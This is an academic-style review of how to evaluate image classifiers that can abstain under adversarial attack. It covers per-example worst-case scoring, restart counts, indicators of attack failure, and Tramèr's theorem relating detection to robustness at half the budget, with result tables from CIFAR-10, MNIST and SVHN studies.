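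Researchers who publish a classifier usually don't know how it will be used, so results for a single assumed cost are of limited help to readers. The robust error curve is more useful, provided it has enough points where it rises steeply. Reducing a curve to one number brings back the problem. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 confidence measures on six datasets, without any attacks. Replacing the usual summary, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (AURC), with the paper's own AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of the six datasets.

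A small example shows how the two summaries differ. A classifier accepts ten images one at a time, most confident first, and mislabels one of them. If the mistake moves from first place to second, the average selective risk falls by 0.10, but if it moves from ninth to tenth, the average falls by only 0.01. AUGRC falls by 0.01 in both cases, because it divides the number of mistakes by all ten images rather than by those accepted so far. Traub and colleagues consider selective risk suitable for a classifier with a fixed threshold, but not for averaging over all thresholds.

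It would be even more useful if researchers published three results for each test image: the classifier's output on the clean version, whether any attack within the budget produced an accepted misclassification, and the smallest perturbation found that forces an abstention. Readers could then calculate the weighted sum, Tramèr's risk and the total robust loss for whatever cost of abstention applies to them.

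## Whether a low success rate shows a strong classifier or a weak attack

The comparisons so far assume that published error rates are accurate, but each rate depends on the worst perturbation within the budget, and nobody can try them all. On a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels in an 8-bit file, which allows more than $10^{3700}$ different images. A PGD run with 100 steps checks about 100 of them. If the run fails, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

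### Scoring each image by its worst case

Suppose three attacks run on the same ten images. The first succeeds on images 1, 2 and 3, the second on 3, 4 and 5, and the third on 1, 5 and 6. Each attack has a success rate of 30%, so the average is also 30%. But an attacker who tries all three can fool the classifier on six images, so the correct estimate is 60%.

Stutz and colleagues call this a per-example worst-case evaluation, and they pool every restart as well as every attack. Laidlaw and Feizi likewise combine their six attacks image by image. The table lists their eight CARL networks for CIFAR-10, ordered by how often they abstain on clean images. The last column is the share of vulnerable images that the strongest single attack missed.

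| CARL network | Clean abstentions | Weakest attack | Strongest attack | Any of the six | Missed by the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell^{(1)}$, λ = 1/2 | 3.7% | 40.3% (sum) | 54.0% (DeepFool) | 55.2% | 2% |
| $\ell^{(2)}$, λ = 1/4 | 16.8% | 26.9% (sum) | 48.1% (DeepFool) | 49.3% | 2% |
| $\ell^{(2)}$, λ = 1/3 | 27.3% | 15.1% (sum) | 35.9% (DeepFool) | 40.1% | 10% |
| $\ell^{(1)}$, λ = 1 | 30.0% | 13.5% (sum) | 30.1% (switch) | 35.8% | 16% |
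| $\ell^{(2)}$, λ = 1/2 | 34.3% | 10.2% (sum) | 22.3% (switch) | 28.2% | 21% |
| $\ell^{(1)}$, λ = 2 | 41.3% | 10.9% (sum) | 16.0% (interp) | 20.1% | 20% |
| $\ell^{(1)}$, λ = 4 | 45.3% | 6.8% (DeepFool-Abstain) | 11.3% (abstain) | 13.9% | 19% |
| $\ell^{(2)}$, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 4.1% (DeepFool-Abstain) | 9.0% (interp) | 12.1% | 26% |

No attack is strongest in every case. A single attack also misses more errors on networks that abstain more, so relying on one attack would favour those networks. The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of network. For example, attacking the network trained with $\ell^{(1)}$ and λ = 1 using only the sum loss would have given an error of 13.5%. All six attacks together achieved about the same error against the λ = 4 network, which abstains on 1.5 times as many clean images.

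DeepFool-Abstain found fewer accepted misclassifications than the simple version of DeepFool on all eight networks, by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. This is surprising because Laidlaw and Feizi designed it to correct a weakness in the simple version. Perhaps a more accurate step matters little when the attack has 50 steps to correct earlier errors. The published rates don't show whether DeepFool-Abstain succeeded on some images that the other attacks missed.

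### The MNIST results

On MNIST, PGD with the interp and switch losses found no adversarial examples on any of the six CARL networks. An evaluator who used only these two losses would have reported an adversarial error of 0.0%, while all six attacks together reached 3.4% to 6.7%.

The zero success rates should have raised suspicion anyway. The networks mislabel 0.2% to 0.5% of clean images, and an attacker can leave those images unchanged, so a working attack should succeed at least that often. Perhaps the two attacks started from images that the networks already mislabeled without abstaining, and moved them into the abstain region. Laidlaw and Feizi may also have measured the attack success rate and the clean error rate on different images.

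One of DeepFool's two versions had the highest or joint highest success rate on every MNIST network, although DeepFool had been left out of training. On the network trained with $\ell^{(2)}$ and λ = 2, the four PGD losses succeeded on 4.8%, 0.7%, 0% and 0% of images, so together they succeeded on at most 5.5%. At least one of the six attacks succeeded on 6.7% of images, so DeepFool must have added at least 1.2 percentage points. Without DeepFool, the network would have looked more robust only because the test attacks resembled those used in training.

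The study's MNIST results for $\ell^{(1)}$ with λ = 4 and λ = 16 are identical in every column, from clean accuracy to each attack's success rate. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to match exactly, so one row is probably a copying error, and the λ = 16 result is best ignored.

The other flaw is that the consistency check was tested only against PGD with 100 steps. Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem suggests how much error this attack could have missed. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the adversarial error of an ideal check with radius 0.2 can be no higher than the natural error of one with radius 0.1, which is about 3.3%. PGD found an error of 0.6%, so the true figure could be more than five times as high. The check beats every CARL network once the weight on adversarial error exceeds about 1.2 if its adversarial error is 0.6%, but only above a weight of 24 if that error is 3.3%.

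### How many restarts are enough

Restarts help because a single run depends on where it begins. If a run from a random start succeeds on a particular image with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each run of an attack on an image succeeds independently with probability $p$. If $p=0.1$, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 65% with ten runs and more than 99% with 50. If $p=0.01$, the chance with 50 runs is only 39%, although the image is equally vulnerable.

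Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total on SVHN. Their best single run gave CCAT a robust error of 23.6%, and no other run exceeded 13.7%. When they kept the worst result for each image across all runs, the error was 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the best single run gave 52.1%, close to the 56.0% from all runs combined.

They conclude that CCAT is harder to attack, which is true in the sense that an attacker needs more computation. But the same figures suggest the error estimate for CCAT is less reliable. When new runs keep finding vulnerable images that earlier runs missed, further runs would probably find more. By contrast, the five best runs against adversarial training all gave errors between 51.4% and 52.1%, and combining all 84 runs added little to the error.

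### A stronger attack on CCAT

Chen and colleagues later retrained CCAT and compared Stutz and colleagues' attack with their own. They ran the earlier attack with ten restarts of 1,000 steps and one initial step size. Their own attack, which targets each wrong class in turn and tries three step sizes, used about three times as many steps in total.

The table gives robust accuracy, which is 100% minus Tramèr's robust risk with detection, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last two columns also include AutoAttack, and the last is for an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold.

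| Dataset and budget | CCAT, earlier attack | CCAT, new attack | CCAT, all attacks | Adversarial training, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

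CCAT's training did not include the larger budget in each pair, and robustness to such attacks was its main claimed advantage. On SVHN at 16/255, the earlier attack alone would have made CCAT look about five times as robust as adversarial training, but with all the attacks CCAT is less robust. Its advantage at the larger budget remains on MNIST but not on the two colour datasets.

Under the earlier attack, doubling the budget on SVHN lowered CCAT's robust accuracy by less than two points. The larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does and many more, so such a small drop should make an evaluator doubt the attack. Under the new attack, doubling the budget lowered robust accuracy by 36 points.

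### Attacks that ignore the abstention rule

Chen and colleagues' tests of CPR, their consistency check, show how much AutoAttack misses by not accounting for abstention. The high-confidence attack in the table also doesn't account for the check, while the full adaptive attack is designed to produce a confident wrong label both before and after the check. All figures are robust accuracies with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

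| Dataset and base network | No check | Check, AutoAttack | Check, high-confidence attack | Check, full adaptive attack | Check, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 45.1% | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 52.0% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.6% | 60.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.7% | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |

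With AutoAttack alone, a standard test, adding the check to the adversarially trained SVHN network appears to raise robust accuracy by 19.1 points. With all the attacks, the gain is 10.7 points. Across the four rows, AutoAttack alone overstates the check's benefit by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9.

On the colour datasets, most of the correction comes from seeking high confidence, which needs no knowledge of how the check works. Attacking through the check lowers accuracy by at most another 0.8 points. This step matters more on MNIST, where the high-confidence attack left the TRADES network with a robust accuracy of 98.4%, slightly above AutoAttack's 98.1%, and only the full adaptive attack brought it down to 95.8%. The difference between datasets probably comes from the radius of the check, which is a third of the budget on MNIST but less than a fifth on the colour datasets. Within that smaller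 radius, an image that gets a confident wrong label is likely to have neighbours with the same label.

Chen and colleagues also compared three inner attacks, which try to force an abstention. Here every abstention within the budget counts as an error:

| Dataset and base network | Low confidence at the image | Low confidence before and after the check | Different labels before and after the check |
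|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 50.9% | 12.3% | 65.8% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 7.6% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 42.6% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 51.0% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 44.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 45.9% | 51.1% | 53.1% |

The attack that directly seeks different labels is the strongest of the three on one MNIST network, where it leaves 0.4% robust accuracy, and the weakest on the adversarially trained one, where it leaves 65.8%. Used alone, it would suggest that the training method makes this large a difference, but with all three attacks the adversarially trained network's accuracy is at most 12.3%. On the colour datasets, the simplest attack, which ignores the check, is the strongest in every row. An attacker who knows the abstention rule can write an objective to suit it, but PGD may still optimise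 a simpler objective better.

### Checks that expose a broken attack

An evaluator can often detect a failing attack by looking at how the run went. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six common problems into automatic tests:

| Problem | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Treat the faulty component as the identity when computing gradients |
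| Erratic loss | At 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs by at least 10% on average from its value at the image | Average the loss over random changes |
| Lost success | The last image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The best loss improved in the last ten steps by at least 1% of its range over the whole run | Use more steps or another step size |
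| Wrong model | The result fools the simplified model under attack, but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the objective |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even when it may change the image without limit | Change the objective |

The first two tests need only a few images, and Pintor and colleagues run them before the full attack. They then check whether the attack discarded a successful example, stopped searching too early or targeted the wrong model. If the attack still fails for no apparent reason, they run the test without a perturbation budget.

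When a classifier can abstain, an attack in these tests must count as successful only if the classifier accepts an image and mislabels it. Successes are then especially easy to miss, because an attack can pass through a small region where this happens and end in the abstain region. That would explain why the interp and switch losses scored below the clean error rate on MNIST. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded.

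The wrong-model test detects attacks that fool the network but end in abstention, as AutoAttack often does against CPR. The test without a budget also still works, because an attacker with no limit can replace a cat with a picture of a dog that the classifier accepts. An attack that fails has therefore missed an easy solution, unless the classifier accepts no picture from any wrong class.

Pintor and colleagues applied their tests to two defences that abstain. One is a detector from the several that Yu and colleagues combined, and the other is deep neural rejection, which adds an abstain class. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images, with Auto-PGD in the two middle columns. The scaled loss divides one difference between logits by another.

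| Defence | Original evaluation repeated | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, scaled loss | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of Yu and colleagues' detectors | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The original evaluations used a form of PGD whose step length depends on the size of the gradient. The gradients were very small, so the attack hardly moved. According to the tests, the search was unfinished on 74% of the images for the detector and on all of them for deep neural rejection. Pintor and colleagues restored the normal step length for the detector and doubled the number of steps to 100. For deep neural rejection, they used more steps and an objective that kept the attack from getting stuck in the abstain class.

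An automatic attack wasn't a reliable substitute for this work. Auto-PGD with the scaled loss could not get past the detector's abstention rule on most images. Many of deep neural rejection's outputs were nearly equal, which made the loss's divisor tiny and the loss useless for guiding the attack. Someone who ran only this version would have reported a robust accuracy of 68% for a detector that fails on almost every image.

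Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all six tests doesn't prove robustness, because a better attack may still exist. The tests also don't cover every choice an evaluator makes. For example, an attack can converge properly on one wrong class when targeting another would have worked.

### How recent papers test their classifiers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who train a second network to check the first, avoid several of these mistakes in their 2026 evaluation. They attack each competing detector through its own score, and on CIFAR-10 between 98% and 100% of the adversarial examples got past the four competitors. With a score based on all the logits, the attack even reversed the ranking, so that a clean image scored as more suspicious than an attacked one about 98% of the time.

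They also provide evidence that their attack on the second network works. When they left out the training on attacked images, the network accepted 99.8% of adversarial examples, up from 53.8%. The attack can defeat a network of the same design, so a broken attack is unlikely to be the only reason for the lower rate against the full method.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far confirm that every retained example stays within the budget and gets the intended wrong label from the first network. Across their tests, attacks on the first network succeeded at least 96.4% of the time. But these checks provide little evidence of how thoroughly the attack searched for images that the second network would also accept. PGD and Auto-PGD had 80 steps each, whereas Stutz and colleagues needed up to 1,000 against CCAT.

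Three L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 got between 57.1% and 57.5% of their adversarial examples accepted. Their agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that they found all the vulnerable images. Against the CARL network with $\ell^{(1)}$ and λ = 1, PGD with three different losses had similar rates of 27.1%, 28.7% and 30.1%, while all six attacks together reached 35.8%. The first three attacks may overlap more, since one of them refines AutoAttack's results with the same kind of PGD. A worst-case score for each image would show how much they overlap.

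Sournac and colleagues (2026) tested mainly with AutoAttack, which has the weakness seen with CPR. Papers also set different limits on how often a classifier may abstain on clean inputs, from 1% in Stutz and colleagues to about 5% in Vashagh and Razavi-Far, so the published rates can't be compared directly.

The public benchmarks RobustBench and AttackBench do not solve this problem. AttackBench does not account for abstention, and RobustBench tests submitted models with AutoAttack. RobustBench flags a result as doubtful if an attack that uses no gradients beats the gradient-based ones, which is a sign of gradient masking. That flag wouldn't reveal an attack that changes labels but keeps producing inputs on which the classifier abstains.

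## Whether abstention makes a classifier harder to fool

No set of attacks can prove that a classifier is robust, but a good score can also be checked against theory. Several theorems relate what a classifier can achieve by abstaining to what an ordinary classifier, which always answers, can achieve. If the score of an abstaining classifier implies that an ordinary classifier could be far better than any yet built, the score is probably wrong.

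### Abstaining near the boundary

The simplest result is Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem, given earlier, that an ideal consistency check with radius $\gamma^*$ has a natural error of $F(\gamma^*)$ and an adversarial error of at most $F(\varepsilon-\gamma^*)$. Here $F(r)$ is the share of clean images with a signed margin of at most $r$. The signed margin is an image's distance to the nearest boundary, positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong.

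The formula for natural error holds because a clean image gets a correct answer only if its predicted label is right and the boundary is more than γ* away. The argument for adversarial error uses the fact that moving an image changes its signed margin by at most the distance moved. An accepted misclassification has a signed margin below −γ*, and the attacker moved the image by at most ε, so the clean image had a signed margin below ε − γ*.

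Laidlaw and Feizi estimated $F$ for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by attacking it at several radii and recording how often each attack succeeded. A normal distribution with mean 0.0298 and standard deviation 0.0406 fitted the results well at small radii. With γ* = 4/255, or about 0.0157, the threshold lies 0.35 standard deviations below the mean, which gives $F(\gamma^*)$ = 36.4%. The budget is 8/255, so ε − γ* is also 4/255 and the limit on adversarial error is 36.4% too. The table compares such predictions with the measured errors:

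| Radius γ* | Natural error, predicted | Natural error, measured | Adversarial error, predicted limit | Adversarial error, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1% | 22.9% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 36.4% | 37.1% | 36.4% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 51.5% | 50.3% | 23.1% | 11.7% |

The measured natural errors are close to the predicted ones. The measured adversarial errors fall further below the limit as the radius grows, which accounts for most of the check's apparent benefit. With both errors weighted equally, the predicted sums are 74.6, 72.8 and 74.6, so the theorem guarantees almost no improvement at any radius, although the measured sums fall from 73.8 to 62.0.

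The gap may be real, because an attacker can get past the check only with a wrong label that holds everywhere within γ* of the perturbed image, and some regions with a wrong label may be too thin for that. But Laidlaw and Feizi attacked the check only with PGD, which may have missed misclassified images that the check would accept. We can't tell from the theorem which explanation is right.

The predictions also depend on the fitted curve, which is useful only at small radii. On MNIST the fitted mean margin is 0.887, but changing each pixel value by at most 0.5 can turn any digit into a plain grey square, so most digits can't be more than 0.5 from the boundary.

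### An equivalence at half the budget

$F(4/255)$ is also the standard robust error of the ordinary network at a budget of 4/255. An ideal check with that radius therefore lets the network do as well against perturbations of 8/255 as it did without it against perturbations of 4/255. Tramèr proves this for any classifier and also proves the converse.

If an ordinary classifier has a standard robust error of β at budget ε/2, adding an ideal consistency check with radius ε/2 produces a classifier whose robust risk with detection at budget ε is at most β.

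Let $x$ be a clean image whose neighbours within ε/2 all get the correct label. The new classifier finds no disagreement and answers correctly on $x$. Now suppose it accepts a wrong label for some $\tilde{x}$ within ε of $x$. The ordinary classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of $\tilde{x}$, including the point halfway between $x$ and $\tilde{x}$. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of $x$, where every label is correct, so no such $\tilde{x}$ exists. Tramèr states the theorem for any measure of distance, but this step needs a halfway point, which always exists when the distance comes from a norm and may not otherwise.

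The new classifier is more robust, but its error on clean images (its natural error) can be as high as the old classifier's robust error at ε/2. This is why the CIFAR-10 network's natural error rose from 22.9% to 37.1%.

For the converse, suppose a classifier that can abstain has a robust risk with detection of β at budget ε. An ordinary classifier can use it as follows:

1. If the abstaining classifier accepts the input, output its label.
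2. If it abstains, search within ε/2 of the input for anything that it accepts, and output that label.
3. If the search finds nothing, output a random label.

The standard robust error of this ordinary classifier at ε/2 is at most β. If the abstaining classifier is robust on a clean image $x$, it labels $x$ correctly and never accepts a wrong label within ε of $x$. The attacker moves $x$ by at most ε/2. If the abstaining classifier accepts the perturbed image, its label is right. If it abstains, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of the perturbed one, because $x$ itself is such an image. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from $x$, so its label is also right.

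A one-dimensional example shows why the guarantee stops at half the budget. Distances are in units of 1/255, and ε is 8. The classifier accepts an image as a cat up to a distance of 1, abstains from 1 to 9, and accepts it as a dog beyond 9. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, where the only accepted inputs are labelled cat. Moving it to 6 shifts the search to 2 to 10, where the only accepted inputs are labelled dog.

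Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits the codeword 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two bits, the result is neither codeword, so the receiver can tell that an error occurred. If the receiver corrects the message to the nearest codeword, it can repair only one flipped bit. When the sender transmits 000, for example, 001 is corrected to 000, but 011 becomes 111. A code that detects a given number of errors can correct about half as many. In Tramèr's analogy, clean images are the codewords, the perturbation is the noise, and abstaining corresponds to detecting an error without correcting it.

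The equivalence also extends limits on ordinary classifiers to classifiers that can abstain. Suppose that, for some task, every ordinary classifier with a natural error of at most α has a standard robust error of at least β at budget ε. Then every classifier that can abstain and has a natural error of at most α must have a robust risk with detection of at least β at budget 2ε. Tramèr's text gives ε/2 instead of 2ε, which appears to be a slip, since his theorem halves the budget in going from the abstaining classifier to the ordinary one.

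### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the converse to examine 14 published detectors. For each one he calculated the robust accuracy that its published error rates implied at budget ε. He then compared this with the best ordinary classifier he knew of at ε/2. These are the eight detectors he examined on CIFAR-10:

| Norm | Detector's budget ε | Detector's robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier at ε/2 |
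|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| L2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| L2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| L2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| L∞ | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| L∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| L∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| L∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

The detector with an L2 budget of 2.9 implies that a slow classifier that never abstains can reach 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Across three datasets, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the abstention rule.

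One MNIST result can't be right, regardless of how well other defenses perform. The detector's implied robust accuracy was at least 74% at an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can usually replace a digit with a genuine example of another. The detector must then either accept the replacement and give a wrong answer, or abstain on a normal image.

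The comparison classifiers date from about 2021, so the test needs newer records. In 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that exceeding 67% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 was difficult even for the best adversarially trained models. That is well below what the last two rows of the table imply, since a classifier that is right on 81% of images at 10/255 is right on at least 81% at 8/255, where the attacker has fewer options. Tests of a new detector should use the current record at half the detector's budget.

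A detector that passes this test may still be weak, since a poor attack can also produce a modest score. Chen and colleagues' own defence, CPR, passes easily because its 57.1% at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 57.1% at 4/255, below the 79% already known in 2021. The 2026 detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far also passes, since its published rates imply a robust accuracy of only about 30% at 8/255.

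### A classifier too slow to run

One objection is that the ordinary classifier in Tramèr's proof would be too slow for anyone to use. If an abstaining classifier answers correctly on clean images and abstains on everything else, the search would have to find one exact image among all those within ε/2 of the input. On CIFAR-10, with a search radius of 4/255 and 8-bit files, that range can contain more than $10^{2900}$ images. Perhaps a good detector is possible, and the implied classifier looks like a breakthrough only because of the slow search.

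Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make a classifier more robust. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data. An adversarially trained network can already classify all the perturbed CIFAR-10 training images correctly, so its errors come from generalizing to new images. For a simple artificial problem, Schmidt and colleagues proved that greater robustness requires more data, regardless of computing power. The search in Tramèr's construction uses extra computation only when classifying an input, and it needs no more training data. If a detector had the published robustness, the search would therefore overcome a shortage of data through computation alone.

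This reply is persuasive for ordinary image collections but isn't a proof. Other researchers have built artificial problems on which learning a robust classifier is computationally infeasible, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Tramèr acknowledges that his theorem can't extend those results to classifiers that abstain, because it yields only a slow classifier. An efficient detector could therefore exist for a problem that has no efficient robust classifier. He doubts that natural images are such a problem, since human vision is presumably both efficient and robust to small changes. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) approaches the comparison from cryptography.

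The theorem's proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The theorem therefore doesn't cover attacks that place a sticker of limited area over part of a picture, because area doesn't obey that inequality.

### How much a doubled budget is worth

A defender usually faces a fixed budget ε, against which the factor of two can be a substantial gain, although Tramèr concludes that the option to abstain helps robustness little, if at all. In the CIFAR-10 example, an ideal check with radius 4/255 would lower the robust risk from 50.9% to 37.1%. The gain equals the share of images whose distance from the boundary is between ε/2 and ε, so it depends on the network and the budget.

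The gain can be far larger. On MNIST, adding CPR with a radius of 0.1 lowered the robust risk of Chen and colleagues' TRADES network at a budget of 0.4 from 100% to 13.3%, while losing only about 1% of the correct answers on clean digits. With an ideal check, the risk would have been at most 10.7%, the network's error at a budget of 0.3. CPR does slightly worse, probably because its short attack sometimes misses a neighbour with a different label.

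These gains come from a network that was already robust at a smaller distance. To beat the factor of two, a method would have to outperform the consistency check in the proof, and Laidlaw and Feizi's results show little sign of that. Every CARL network they trained on CIFAR-10 has a natural or adversarial error of at least 35.6%, so its robust risk with detection can't be lower than that. By this measure, learning where to abstain improves on the ideal check's 37.1% by at most 1.5 percentage points.

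Results with mathematical guarantees fit the same pattern. The two methods that Tramèr compares prove these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Budget with abstention | Proved accuracy with abstention | Budget without abstention | Proved accuracy without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

These figures are more reliable than the measured ones because no attack can lower them. But two pairs of results are weak evidence for a general rule. Tramèr also notes that his theorem means less here, because anyone with unlimited time could prove a classifier's robustness by checking every possible perturbation. So it would not be surprising if a slow classifier had a better guarantee than any known one.

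### When abstaining has a cost

Tramèr's theorems let the classifier abstain on perturbed images without penalty. Chen and colleagues generalise the consistency-check theorem to their robust error curve, on which an abstention within αε of the clean image counts as an error. Let $f$ be an ordinary classifier, and let $f_\delta$ abstain on every input within δε of its boundary. Then

$$R^{\text{rej}}_{\varepsilon}(f_\delta,\alpha)\le R_{\varepsilon'}(f),\qquad \varepsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\varepsilon\}$$

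The two terms correspond to the attacker's two options. To force an abstention with a perturbation of at most αε, the attacker must move the image to within δε of a boundary, so a correctly labelled clean image must start within (α + δ)ε of one. To get a wrong label accepted with a perturbation of at most ε, the attacker must move the image at least δε past a boundary, so the clean image must start within (1 − δ)ε of one. A larger radius makes accepted mistakes harder to cause and abstentions easier to force. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but the argument works for any number.

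The two terms are equal when δ = (1 − α)/2, and ε′ is then as small as possible, at (1 + α)ε/2. Applied to the curve fitted to Laidlaw and Feizi's CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255, this gives:

| Abstentions count as errors up to | Best radius for the check | Equivalent budget without abstention | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images only) | 4/255 | 4/255 | 36.4% |
| 0.1ε | 3.6/255 | 4.4/255 | 37.9% |
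| 0.5ε | 2/255 | 6/255 | 43.9% |
| ε | 0 | 8/255 | 51.5% |

The top row is Tramèr's case, where the factor is two. In general the factor is 2/(1 + α), which shrinks as more abstentions count as errors and reaches 1 when all of them do.

Adapting Tramèr's search gives the converse. Suppose a classifier answers correctly everywhere within αε of an image and never accepts a wrong label within ε. An ordinary classifier that searches within (1 − α)ε/2 of its input for a point the first classifier accepts, and returns that point's label, is then robust on that image up to (1 + α)ε/2. The search can reach a point within αε of the clean image, where the answer is correct, and it never goes beyond ε. A good score for an abstaining classifier at any α therefore implies that a slow but robust ordinary classifier exists, and its budget grows with α. At α = 0.5, an evaluator should compare the score with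 the best ordinary classifier at three quarters of the budget.

No method can beat the factor 2/(1 + α) on every problem. Suppose two images with different labels are (1 + α)ε apart. An attacker can move one of them by ε, to a point αε from the other. If the classifier gives that point the other image's label, the attack on the moved image succeeds. If it gives any other output, including an abstention, the classifier fails on the image that stayed. Any classifier therefore fails on at least one of the two, while an ordinary classifier with its boundary halfway between them is robust at every budget below (1 + α)ε/2. Chen and colleagues use another example to prove that their limit is tight, but in that example the ordinary classifier mislabels the vulnerable image even before an attack.

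On a favourable problem, one check radius can work for many penalties for abstaining. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels every clean image correctly and every image is at least 3ε/4 from the boundary. With a check of radius ε/4, the classifier never accepts a wrong label within ε and never abstains within ε/2. Its total robust loss is therefore zero under every step loss that stops penalising abstentions at ε/2 or earlier. If all the images lie between 3ε/4 and ε from the boundary, the same classifier without the check fails on every image.

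### Any larger abstain region

The theorems so far concern abstention near a boundary, but a network such as CARL can learn to abstain anywhere. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* proves a trade-off that doesn't depend on where the abstain region lies. In a two-class problem with a fixed decision boundary, enlarging the abstain region raises the natural error and lowers the adversarial error.

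The proof compares the inputs in the added part of the region. The classifier now abstains on some clean inputs there that it used to label correctly, which raises the natural error. It also abstains on some perturbed inputs there that it used to mislabel, which lowers the adversarial error. No other inputs change either error. For both changes to be strict, the added part must contain some inputs of each kind.

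The theorem holds wherever the abstention region is placed, but it gives little indication of how much adversarial error falls for a given rise in natural error. In the paper's example, two classes of numbers follow exponential distributions with rates 1.5 and 0.5, which an attack changes to 1.2 and 0.7. With the boundary at about 1.10, the natural error is 31% and the adversarial error is 40%. Abstaining between 0.70 and 1.54 raises the natural error to about 44% and lowers the adversarial error to about 27%. Abstaining only above the boundary, from 1.10 to 2.37, gives the same natural error but an adversarial error of about 30%. For a region to be the best one, a slight extension at each edge must reduce adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added natural error.

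The proof also assumes that the perturbed inputs follow a fixed distribution, whereas an adaptive attacker would change them in response to the new abstention region. Enlarging the region still can't raise the worst-case adversarial error, since it only removes accepted mistakes. But it may not lower the error if the attacker can find another accepted mistake for every one removed.

The theorem assumes that the boundary stays fixed and that one abstain region contains the other, so it doesn't rule out reducing both errors by retraining. The CARL network more than halved the adversarial error on MNIST without raising the natural error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network had learned a different boundary as well as an abstain region.

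### Beyond the factor of two

Abstention can help more when the defender has extra information. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives the unlabeled, possibly perturbed test images before it chooses a classifier. An earlier guarantee for such learners, without abstention, required some classifier to be robust at twice the attacker's budget ε. The paper's method adds a consistency check with radius ε/3 and requires a classifier robust only at 2ε/3, so it can tolerate perturbations three times as large for the same data.

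Their proof uses the point a third of the way from the clean image to the perturbed one. Suppose the learner finds a classifier that gives the correct label everywhere within ε/3 of that point. If the check accepts the perturbed image, the classifier gives a single label everywhere within ε/3 of that image. Both regions contain the point two thirds of the way along the line, so the accepted label must be correct.

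Such a classifier is hard to find because the learner doesn't know where the clean image was, so it has to look for one that is robust over a wider area, which may not exist. The practical version of the method is based on this idea but has no such guarantee. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached a robust accuracy of 73.9%, compared with the 66.6% that Palumbo and colleagues cite as the record for classifiers that always answer. Tramèr's result suggests comparing it instead with the 79% for ordinary classifiers at 4/255, although his theorems concern a fixed classifier, not one that learns from the test images.

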